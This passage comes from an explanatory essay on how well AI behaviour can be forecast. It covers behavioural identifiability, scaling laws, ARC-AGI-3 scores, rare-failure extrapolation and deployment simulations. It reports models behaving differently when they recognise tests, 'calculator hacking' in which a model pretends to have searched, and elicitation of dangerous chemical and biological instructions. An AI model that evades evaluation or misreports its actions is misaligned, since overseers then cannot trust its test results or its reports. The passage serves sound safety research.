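An AI could therefore choose treatment 1 while believing that it harms nobody, or that it harms 40% of patients. The paper's formula uses the new treatment's success rate where this calculation uses its failure rate. Both give the same range here, but the paper's version is probably a mistake, because it would put the harm at 1 instead of 0 for two treatments that always work.

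Beliefs about fairness are even harder to infer. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair to someone if the AI would expect the same outcome had that person belonged to another group. If the average recorded outcome for the person's group is E, the difference the AI expects could be anything from −E to 1 − E. Because this range always includes 0 and has a width of 1, behaviour alone can never show that an AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they are close to fair.

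### How far do AI agents fit the theory?

These results are more favourable to behavioural prediction than the switch example, because they show that a record of behaviour can sometimes rule out a decision under conditions nobody has observed. But they depend on strong assumptions. The AI must understand its original environment, know about the intervention, and choose the best option according to its world model. The observer must know what the AI is trying to achieve. The record must also include every available decision in every situation, which it doesn't if the AI always chooses treatment 1 and never treatment 0.

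Bellot and colleagues list further limitations of their analysis. Their world models do not allow feedback loops, and the theorem assumes unlimited data. An AI that refuses certain actions whatever their expected benefit would not fit these assumptions either. Their limits on prediction also take into account every world model compatible with the record, however unlikely. A forecaster with good reasons to think model B improbable could make a better prediction, but those reasons would have to come from outside the record.

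In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model's actions follow from its beliefs and values. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, move through a grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's beliefs about its situation from its activations. They also used the model's moves to fit a value to each situation.

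The fitted values correctly predicted 45% of the model's moves in situations left out of the fitting when it reasoned first, and 29% when the researchers forced it to move without reasoning. Random guessing among the four directions would get 25% right. The average loss from not taking the best move, given the estimated beliefs and values, was 0.47 without reasoning and 0.27 with it. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and then walked into it.

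Some of this gap may come from measurement error. The classifiers identified the model's exact position only 13% of the time after it had reasoned, and the fitted values may poorly describe what it was pursuing. Larger models may also act more consistently. Still, assuming that this agent always chose the best available move would often lead to wrong predictions.

### Which further data help?

Records from other environments can narrow the range of possible world models. Bellot and colleagues prove that their limits get tighter if the AI is also grounded in environments where someone has set some of the variables experimentally. If the AI and an observer both have the results of a trial in which every patient takes the second drug, the observer knows the preference gap exactly. If only the observer had the results, they would learn about the patients but not about what the AI believes.

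Observing behaviour in varied environments also helps in inferring goals. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function inferred in one environment may fail to predict optimal behaviour once actions have different consequences. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that watching an expert in as few as two sufficiently different environments can remove the ambiguity about the reward function. It proposes ways to choose the environments so that the observer needs few demonstrations.

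Success in varied environments is also evidence of causal knowledge. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of a thermostat, which controls the temperature only while the mechanisms around it stay the same. If someone swapped the wires to the heater and the cooler, it would make a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after many such changes would need to know what each mechanism does. Correlations alone would not give it this knowledge. For example, the same records usually fit both a model in which blood pressure affects a disease and one in which the disease affects blood pressure, but the two models predict different results from changing blood pressure.

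*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent that chooses well under a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximately correct causal model, and that an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. The proof covers tasks in which the agent's decision doesn't change the environment, and it assumes that the observer knows the agent's goal.

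Their method mixes interventions and looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. In the medical example, suppose each patient takes the second drug with probability q. The AI knows q, but not which patients take the drug. Without the drug, treatment 1 is better by 0.2. An AI with model B believes that treatment 0 is better by 0.4 with the drug, so it is indifferent when

0.2(1 − q) = 0.4q

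which gives q = 1/3. An observer who sees the AI switch treatments at one third can work backwards to the 0.4. An AI with model A never switches, so the observer learns which treatment it prefers with the drug but not by how much. To find that out, the observer would need to mix in another condition that favours treatment 0.

Giving an agent varied goals can also reveal what it has learned. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, describe a test that works roughly as follows. Suppose a door opens on 72% of attempts, and success means that it opens exactly a certain number of times in nine attempts. The agent picks that number. If it prefers seven to both six and eight, its choices imply that it estimates the door's chance of opening at between 70% and 80%. More attempts narrow the range.

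*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can recover a model of the whole environment from an agent's choices if the agent is competent at enough goals with several steps. In a simulated environment with 20 states, the method worked well on average even though the agent failed completely at some goals. It cannot work for an agent that pursues only immediate results, because such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. The paper also shows that adapting to new environments takes more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. An agent's success at many tasks is therefore weak evidence about what it will do after an intervention.

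Lu and colleagues doubt that any realistic agent is competent at everything. They prove that an imperfect agent that chooses its actions from the current state and goal alone falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently long goal. Observers can therefore recover its world model only in the parts of the environment where it performs well. Elsewhere, a wrong model can fit the same behaviour. Their procedure for certifying a part compares the agent's choices with the true probability, so the tester must already know that probability.

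Knowing which mechanisms stay the same can replace some of these experiments. Suppose the observer and the AI know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. Then the results for patients who already had Z = 1 apply to everyone after the intervention. Treatment 1 worked for all of those patients and treatment 0 for half, so the AI will choose treatment 1.

Models A and B both break this assumption, because a patient's type affects both blood pressure and the outcome. An observer who made the assumption when the AI had model B would confidently predict the wrong treatment. Bellot and colleagues use a weaker version, which has to hold only among patients who share some recorded characteristic. It narrows the range of possible preference gaps but does not always determine the AI's choice. An observer cannot confirm either version from the record of treatments, because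 the same frequencies fit models with and without a hidden common cause. The observer would need an experiment on blood pressure, or an understanding of how it affects the disease, and would also have to know that the AI had learned the same thing.

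## How well have empirical forecasts of AI behaviour worked?

Developers have to forecast AI behaviour even where no theorem guarantees success. Before they pay for a large training run, they want to know how capable the new model will be, and before they release it, how often it will misbehave. They usually extrapolate from smaller models, earlier models or a limited number of tests. Researchers have compared enough of these forecasts with the outcomes to show that some properties are much easier to forecast than others.

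### Training loss

The easiest quantity to forecast is the training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability q to the token that comes next, its loss on that token is −ln q, and the training loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 10% would have a loss of about 2.3.

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts the loss from the size of a run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in simpler notation is

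L = E + A/W^α + B/D^β

W is the number of weights in the model and D is the number of tokens it trains on. Researchers estimate the other five numbers from completed runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A run takes about 6WD arithmetic operations, known as its compute, C. If the developer divides the compute between weights and data in the best way, the rest of the loss falls as a power of C:

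L − E ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

For example, if α and β are both 0.3, the exponent is −0.15, and ten times as much compute removes 29% of the reducible loss.

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes the best-known success. The company fitted a curve of this kind to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main training run began, it used the curve to forecast GPT-4's final loss, and the actual loss closely matched the forecast.

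Recent work has found similar accuracy. *Predict before you train* (2026), a study of networks for particle physics, tested its law on five models that used up to 113 times the compute of any model in the fit, and reports a largest error of 0.66%. For language models, *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports that a run using eight times the largest compute in the fit fell on the predicted curve.

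These conditions favour a data-driven forecast because the developer changes only the scale, keeping the design and training data much the same, and averaging over so many tokens removes most of the noise.

Forecasts of a large model's performance from small training runs can fail if the small runs are poor. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million weights and tried to predict the loss of one with 268 million. The result depended mainly on how thoroughly they searched for good hyperparameters, the settings that a researcher chooses before training, such as the size of each adjustment to the weights. No scaling law was visible when they tried four combinations of settings per model size, but the law was accurate when they tried 256.

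Extrapolating much further also magnifies small errors, because the forecast comes to depend on E, which small runs barely constrain. Suppose r is a run's compute relative to the smallest run, and two researchers fit these laws:

L = 1.8 + 1.2 r^(−0.15)

L = 2.0 + 1.0 r^(−0.195)

The two laws agree to within about 0.01 for r between 1 and 100, but at r = 1,000,000 the first gives a loss of 1.95 and the second 2.07. That gap is large compared with the differences developers try to measure between designs, and more small-scale runs would have to be very precise to remove it.

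### Scores on particular tasks

Most people want to know whether a model can do tasks such as answering medical questions or fixing software, rather than what its loss is. A falling loss does not guarantee steady progress on any one task.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the results of an earlier study that had tested models on 46 tasks. On 18 of the tasks (39%), performance followed a simple, predictable curve as the loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse as the models grew, improved and then declined, showed no trend, varied too much for a trend to be clear, or stayed near the floor and then improved suddenly.

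Results on the same task could also differ between studies. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, performance followed a clean trend for one set of models but rose and fell for another. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. On the reading test BoolQ, one study showed no apparent trend because its models were too similar in loss to reveal one.

The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks, so it is not a general success rate. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports better results. It fitted accuracy directly to compute and predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three percentage points. But it excluded runs that scored within five points of random guessing because those scores were too noisy, and these are the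 only runs available when a task is still too hard for small models.

One possible remedy is to make the task easier for small models. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) adds hints to the test questions so that models that would otherwise fail nearly all of them get some right. It then fits accuracy as an S-shaped function of model scale and the amount of help, and uses the curve to predict how the largest models will do without hints. This resembles the advice to vary conditions when inferring an agent's goals, since the hints reveal differences between models that an ordinary test would miss. The method still assumes that one smooth curve describes performance both with and without hints.

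Other forecasters extrapolate over calendar time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that forecasts of future scores improve when they use the dates on which past scores were collected, instead of averaging all the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale and finds that the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The paper extends this trend to October 2028 but calls the forecast naive because it doesn't account for what drives the trend. The trend may already have changed, since every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers.

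### A curve fitted to ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 shows that early scores on a test can reveal little. It consists of small grid-based games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that frontier models scored below 1% in March 2026.

A forecaster could not estimate a rate of improvement from the March scores alone. Those scores were compatible with a curve that stayed near zero for years and with one that reached 90% by the summer. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had provided a second data point, scoring 7.8% on the official setup, according to The Decoder.

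Suppose a forecaster had used these two points to predict the scores of OpenAI's next models. On a straight line, the score s rises by the same amount each month. On an S-shaped (logistic) curve, the log-odds, ln[s/(1 − s)], rise by the same amount each month, so the score rises slowly near 0%, fastest at 50% and slowly again near 100%. We know only that the March score was below 1%, so the ranges below cover starting scores from 0.1% to 0.9%.

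| Month in 2026 | Straight line | S-shaped curve | Actual score, standard setup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 11 to 12% | 21 to 44% | 62.7% |
| November | 15% | 44 to 88% | 70.3% |

The September score is for GPT-6 Astra and comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November score is for GPT-6.2 Astra, and ARC Prize's figure appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026). The straight line was far too low in both months. The S-shaped curve missed the September jump, but its range included the November score. That range is so wide that it would have been hard to use, and it depends heavily on the difference between 0.1% and 0.9% in March, which hardly anyone would have thought important at the time.

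A forecast of ARC-AGI-3 scores would have needed to specify the setup as well as the date, because the choice of setup mattered as much as months of progress. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored about three times as high when the program kept the model's reasoning between moves and summarised older parts of the game instead of cutting them off. With a setup that used the same features, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% rather than 62.7%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with such a setup. On the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored higher with its reasoning turned off (35.2%) than with a little reasoning (17.5%).

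The result also surprised ARC Prize, which designed the test and had expected that even a model that solved the games would need many more actions than a person. With the setup that kept its reasoning between moves, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which a model that works out a game's rules then plays it about as efficiently as people do. This may help explain the jump. If a model's ability to infer rules improves gradually, its score can stay near zero until that ability is good enough for many of the games at once.

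### What can a clean test record rule out?

Safety teams often want to predict something harder than an average score, such as the rate of a behaviour so rare that it never appeared in testing. The rule of three gives a simple statistical bound on that rate.

Suppose each use of a system fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in N tests is

(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)

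To get an upper limit at 95% confidence, we find the value of p that would make a clean record only 5% likely:

e^(−pN) = 0.05, so p = −ln(0.05)/N ≈ 3/N

If the true failure rate were higher than 3/N, the chance of seeing no failures in N tests would be below 5%. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the rate is therefore 3/10,000, or one failure in about 3,300 uses. That rate would allow 300,000 failures over a billion uses.

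The true number could be zero. But if the true rate is one in a million, a tester has a 99% chance of seeing no failures in 10,000 tests, and users will experience about 1,000 failures in a billion uses. The tester would need three billion tests without a failure to lower the upper limit to one expected failure in a billion uses. The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, so the limit of 3/N does not apply to inputs that users send but testers never tried.

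### Extrapolating to rarer failures

Testers can learn more by measuring how close each query came to a failure. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that got a harmless answer once may have a small chance of getting a harmful one if it is repeated. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a specific output, by multiplying the probabilities the model gives to that output's tokens.

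Their method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. It works as follows:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
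4. Extend the line. In n queries, the highest score should be about the one that a share of 1/n exceed, which is ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back into a probability.

The paper prints the formula in step 4 with the sign of b reversed, which looks like a misprint.

The straight line means that −ln p shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives the following forecast:

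| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% |

In this example, running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failures, but the forecast predicts that a much larger deployment would include queries that fail fairly often.

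The overall risk can be high even if no single query is dangerous. If the elicitation probabilities are p(1), p(2) and so on, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is

1 − (1 − p(1))(1 − p(2)) … (1 − p(n))

For 100,000 queries that each have a chance of one in 100,000, this comes to 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on attempts to get instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances from several of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all their settings, which used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

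The average error across all settings was 1.7 powers of ten. If 72% of forecasts were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, and the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was below two percentage points. But when a model is used a billion times, underestimating a tiny probability can still mean many unexpected failures.

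The method also worked in a less hostile setting. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet instructions for various jobs, along with multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice with an average error of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no tested instruction had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the cases where a developer most needs a forecast. Test answers are also only a rough guide to what an agent will do at work.

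One of the method's two assumptions is that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same pool, so their results do not show what happens when users behave differently from testers. They also point out that attackers adapt to the model.

The other assumption is that the pattern in the test's highest scores continues among rarer queries. This could fail if a small group of queries causes the behaviour through a different mechanism. Suppose one query in 50,000 contains a phrase that triggers a harmful behaviour. A test of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including one, so the ten highest scores will almost certainly come from ordinary queries and show no sign of the phrase's effect.

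The tests used at most 1,000 times as many queries as the forecasts were based on. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has tested it at that scale. Methods that estimate the probability of rare outputs from a model's weights are meant to avoid such large samples.

### Forecasts checked after release

The most direct evidence on whether laboratory test results hold after release comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) predicted how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and then measured how often they did.

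The team took a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools it had used. The forecast was the share of bad replies. After release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026.

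The team fixed its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes, although it had updated the method after the model's release. It made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively. Across the three models, the 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. On average, a forecast differed from the observed rate by a factor of 1.75.

Some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, so a forecaster could probably get a high correlation just by knowing which ones. A better test is to compare the simulation with a forecast that every rate will stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this forecast for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but it was no more accurate on average, although OpenAI had predicted in advance that it would be.

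The simulation did better than the no-change forecast on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only three of the nine whose rate changed less. For changes of at least 1.5 times across the models, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI's older tests covered, it was right about the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the older tests. Those tests use prompts that had caused trouble before, so they are good for finding weaknesses but poor for estimating how often ordinary users will encounter them.

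The largest error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of such errors, the team reran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from its observed rate had to come from the simulation. Flaws in the simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The change in users' messages between the two models therefore mattered less than the team had expected, at least over a few months.

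Outside researchers can make similar forecasts from public data, but less accurately. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Simulations using WildChat correctly identified the better behaved of two models 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Several things limit how far these results apply to other systems. The same graders produced both the forecasts and the outcomes, so the two would still agree if the graders consistently missed a kind of deception. The study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and OpenAI's coding agent. Each simulation covered a single reply, but an agent may take hundreds of actions that change files and websites.

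OpenAI has begun to extend the method to agents by having another model simulate their tools' responses. In a test with about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's staff, a model asked to pick the real run from a real and a simulated one picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The study gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 in this setting but does not compare them with outcomes.

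This method, too, cannot reliably predict rare events. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

### When a model can recognise a test

All these forecasts treat test results and real use as samples of the same process. This assumption fails if a model can tell when it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. The model then misbehaves at one rate in tests and another in real use, and testers mostly measure the rate in tests.

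Suppose a model misbehaves once in 100,000 replies when it thinks it is in a test and once in 1,000 when it does not. If it recognises 99% of tests and mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, the observed rates are

in testing: 0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00002

in use: 0.05 × 0.00001 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00095

The model misbehaves about 48 times as often in use as in testing. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the test rate more precisely, but would not bring it closer to the rate in use.

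The recognition rates in this example are realistic. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from each group of ordinary tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Recognition this good implies that the records carry about 0.56 nats of information about their source. At that level, Santos-Grueiro's limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and use exceeds 100 percentage points, so it does not constrain the difference.

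Models that can recognise a test don't necessarily act on it, but evidence is growing that some do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) highlights a result from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. A review of the model's internal activity suggested that, in 43% of the transcripts from one set of safety tests, it had treated the situation as a test and this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32 to 36%. As cheema points out, the 43% figure does not show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

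The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release, and found that the model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96% of cases. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) lists this among several signs that oversight is getting harder. The figure does not show how the model would have acted if it had been sure the situation was real, and the records contain little direct evidence about this because the model considered this possibility of a test in nearly all of them.

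Simulations based on real conversations reduce test awareness because they contain few of the usual clues that a model is being tested. In OpenAI's study, the simulations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real use on all three measures of test awareness. One of these measured how often the model reasoned about the people or programs checking its work, and alignment tests scored more than 500 times as high on it as real conversations did. The simulations' advantage may shrink if models learn to spot simulated conversations or fake tools.

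### Why forecasts go out of date

A forecast that is right when it is made can be wrong a few months later, for instance because the developer has replaced the model. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates of 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracked changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Even careful measurements of the old model would have given poor estimates of those 11 rates for the new one.

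Rates of misbehaviour also change while a model keeps the same name. For a typical kind of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues found more variation while one model was in service than between one model and the next. They could not separate the causes, because OpenAI had also changed the model's instructions during that time and users' habits may have shifted. They suggest forecasting from only the most recent conversations. This helps with gradual change but not with a new tool or a new kind of customer, because past conversations may contain no useful examples of either. If nobody can specify what will change, Bellot and colleagues' theorem on new environments applies, and a forecaster cannot rule out any decision from past behaviour.

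People may also change what they do because of the forecast. This is called performative prediction. Suppose a developer forecasts f harmful errors per 10,000 tasks, and adds enough safeguards to prevent half that number, so that the actual rate is

r = 12 − f/2

A forecast of 12 then produces a rate of 6, while a forecast of 8 produces a rate of 8.

The forecast of 12 was correct for the system without safeguards, but became wrong once it was published. Only the forecast of 8 remains correct after people react to it. Publishing a forecast can also increase harm. If a company announces that its agent rarely makes mistakes, users may stop checking its work, and more of its mistakes will cause harm.

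To find a forecast that stays correct after developers and users react to it, the forecaster needs to know how they will react, which records of the model's behaviour do not show. If a developer responds to a forecast of bad behaviour by retraining or withholding the model, the predicted deployment never happens and the forecast cannot be checked. The forecasts that can be checked are therefore mostly about models that their developers already expected to behave well enough to release.

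## Does looking inside a model predict more than running it?

A model's weights determine how it responds to every input, including inputs no tester has tried. Test runs reveal little about very rare failures, so developers would like to forecast them from the weights.

"Looking inside" a model can mean several things. A researcher may work out a network's mechanism well enough to explain it. A developer may only measure a signal inside the network, such as a pattern of activity associated with flattery, and learn from experience what behaviour usually follows. This is still prediction from records, and it can fail in new conditions for the same reasons as other predictions from records. In mechanistic estimation, an algorithm computes from the weights how often a network will produce some output, without running it on sample inputs and without anyone having to understand the calculation.

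### A network that people understood

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues gave an early example of internal measurements that changed before behaviour did. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the possible sums. The network soon got those sums right but failed on the others. After thousands more passes through the same data, it quite suddenly got nearly all the others right too. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

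The team found that the finished network adds numbers by treating them as angles. For inputs a and b, it gives each candidate answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k takes five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For the correct answer every cosine is 1, so with equal weighting the score is 5. An answer that is off by one scores about −2.

Knowing this, the researchers could go back through the training run and measure how well the network did when they kept only those five frequencies. That measure improved steadily from about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, while the network's ordinary results on new sums barely improved. Those results jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

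A tester who only ran the network would have missed the change. But the researchers identified the five frequencies from the fully trained network, so someone watching the training run for the first time would not have known what to measure. The measure also did not predict when the jump would happen.

Few networks have been explained this completely, and all of them are tiny compared with large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, believes it more or less fully understands some of these networks, the largest of which has 32 weights. ARC put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but did not succeed.

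### Signals that predict the effects of training

Developers can use an internal signal without a full explanation. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues measured traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. To find a direction for flattery, they recorded a model's internal activations while it wrote flattering answers and ordinary ones, and subtracted the averages:

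v = average activation in flattering answers − average activation in ordinary answers

They used such directions to predict how a set of training examples would change a model. For each example, they measured how far its answer lay along v and subtracted the same measurement for the model's own answer to that prompt. If the average difference was large, training on those examples tended to make the model more flattering. A developer can make this forecast before training. After training, how far a model had moved along a direction correlated at 0.76 to 0.97 with how strongly it showed the trait.

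The experiments covered two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights. The researchers built many of the training sets to cause the traits they were measuring, which makes a strong correlation easier to get than with ordinary data. The method also requires someone to name the trait beforehand, so it gives no warning of a behaviour nobody thought to measure.

### The matching sampling principle

Mechanistic estimation aims at behaviours too rare for anyone to have seen. Suppose that a failure requires three conditions to hold at once, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is

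10^(−6) × 10^(−6) × 10^(−6) = 10^(−18)

If a model fails only when three independent conditions occur together, each with a probability of one in a million, a tester would need about 10^18 runs to see one failure. Someone who knew about the conditions could measure each separately, using about three million runs in total. This example comes from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, which makes the case for mechanistic prediction. The gain depends on knowing how the conditions interact, as well as what they are. If they always occurred together, the true failure rate would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

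ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for any network there is a calculation based on its structure that estimates its average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computation.

The formal version involves an estimator G. Let M(c, x) be the network's output, where x is random and c is a context, such as the question that the estimate is about. G receives the weights, the context, a tolerance ε and an explanation π of the network's structure. The explanation can be no longer than a fixed multiple of the weights. The principle requires that:

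- G takes no more time than a fixed multiple of 1/ε² runs of the network
- its squared error, averaged over random contexts, is at most ε² times the average variance of M within a context
- G is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random runs gives exactly that squared error. With ε = 0.01, for example, G must do as well as 10,000 runs in about the time they would take. The context keeps the explanation from simply containing the right answer, because a short explanation cannot contain the answers for every possible context.

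ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose that a network takes 20 binary digits as input, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs and leave the rest at 0, giving

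100/2^20 ≈ 0.0001

This seems unreasonable, and it is badly wrong if the network always outputs 1. ARC replies that such a regularity must have a structural cause that a short explanation could describe, and that the estimator should change its estimate only when it is given that explanation. This rule removes the assumption that every forecast from records depends on. But someone has to find the explanation, so a second version of the principle requires an algorithm that builds it during training, using no more than a fixed multiple of the training computation.

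ARC expects large gains over sampling when a network has a lot of structure, but it had also conjectured that a small gain is always possible. The squared error from N samples is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so a sampler's total squared error over all values of N is infinite. ARC's conjecture, which is stronger than the matching sampling principle, was that some mechanistic estimator always keeps this total finite, which corresponds to a logarithmic speed-up. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that ARC found such estimators for several problems, including estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. The matching sampling principle is still a conjecture.

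### Carrying a distribution through a layer

ARC's most successful estimator uses cumulant propagation, which starts with the cumulants of the random inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first are the averages and the second are the variances and covariances. The third and higher ones measure how far the distribution is from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for which they are all zero.

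A very small network shows how the calculation works. It has two independent inputs, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The hidden layer computes

z₁ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ and z₂ = x₁

and then replaces negative values with zero, an operation known as ReLU, to give h₁ and h₂. The output is h₁ − h₂, again with negative values replaced by zero. We want the average output.

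1. Multiply by the weights. Both z₁ and z₂ have mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
2. Apply ReLU. For a normal variable of this kind, the mean becomes 1/√(2π) = 0.399 and the variance becomes 0.341. The covariance is the sum of a series in the old covariance ρ. Its first two terms, ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π), give 0.179, and the exact value is 0.180.
3. Multiply by the next weights. The difference h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.179 = 0.324.
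4. Apply ReLU again, treating the difference as normal. The average output is √0.324/√(2π) = 0.227.

The correct answer is 0.178, so the estimate is 27% too high. The mistake is in step 4, which treats h₁ − h₂ as a normal variable. A normal variable almost never equals exactly zero, but h₁ − h₂ is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ are both negative, which happens 35% of the time. About 55 random runs would give an equally accurate answer.

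The approximation improves in wide networks, because each neuron then adds up many small contributions, and such sums are close to normal. Tracking the third and higher cumulants corrects much of the remaining error. For a random network with L hidden layers of n neurons each, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, conjecture that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a squared error of at most about

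c(K) × (L/n)^K

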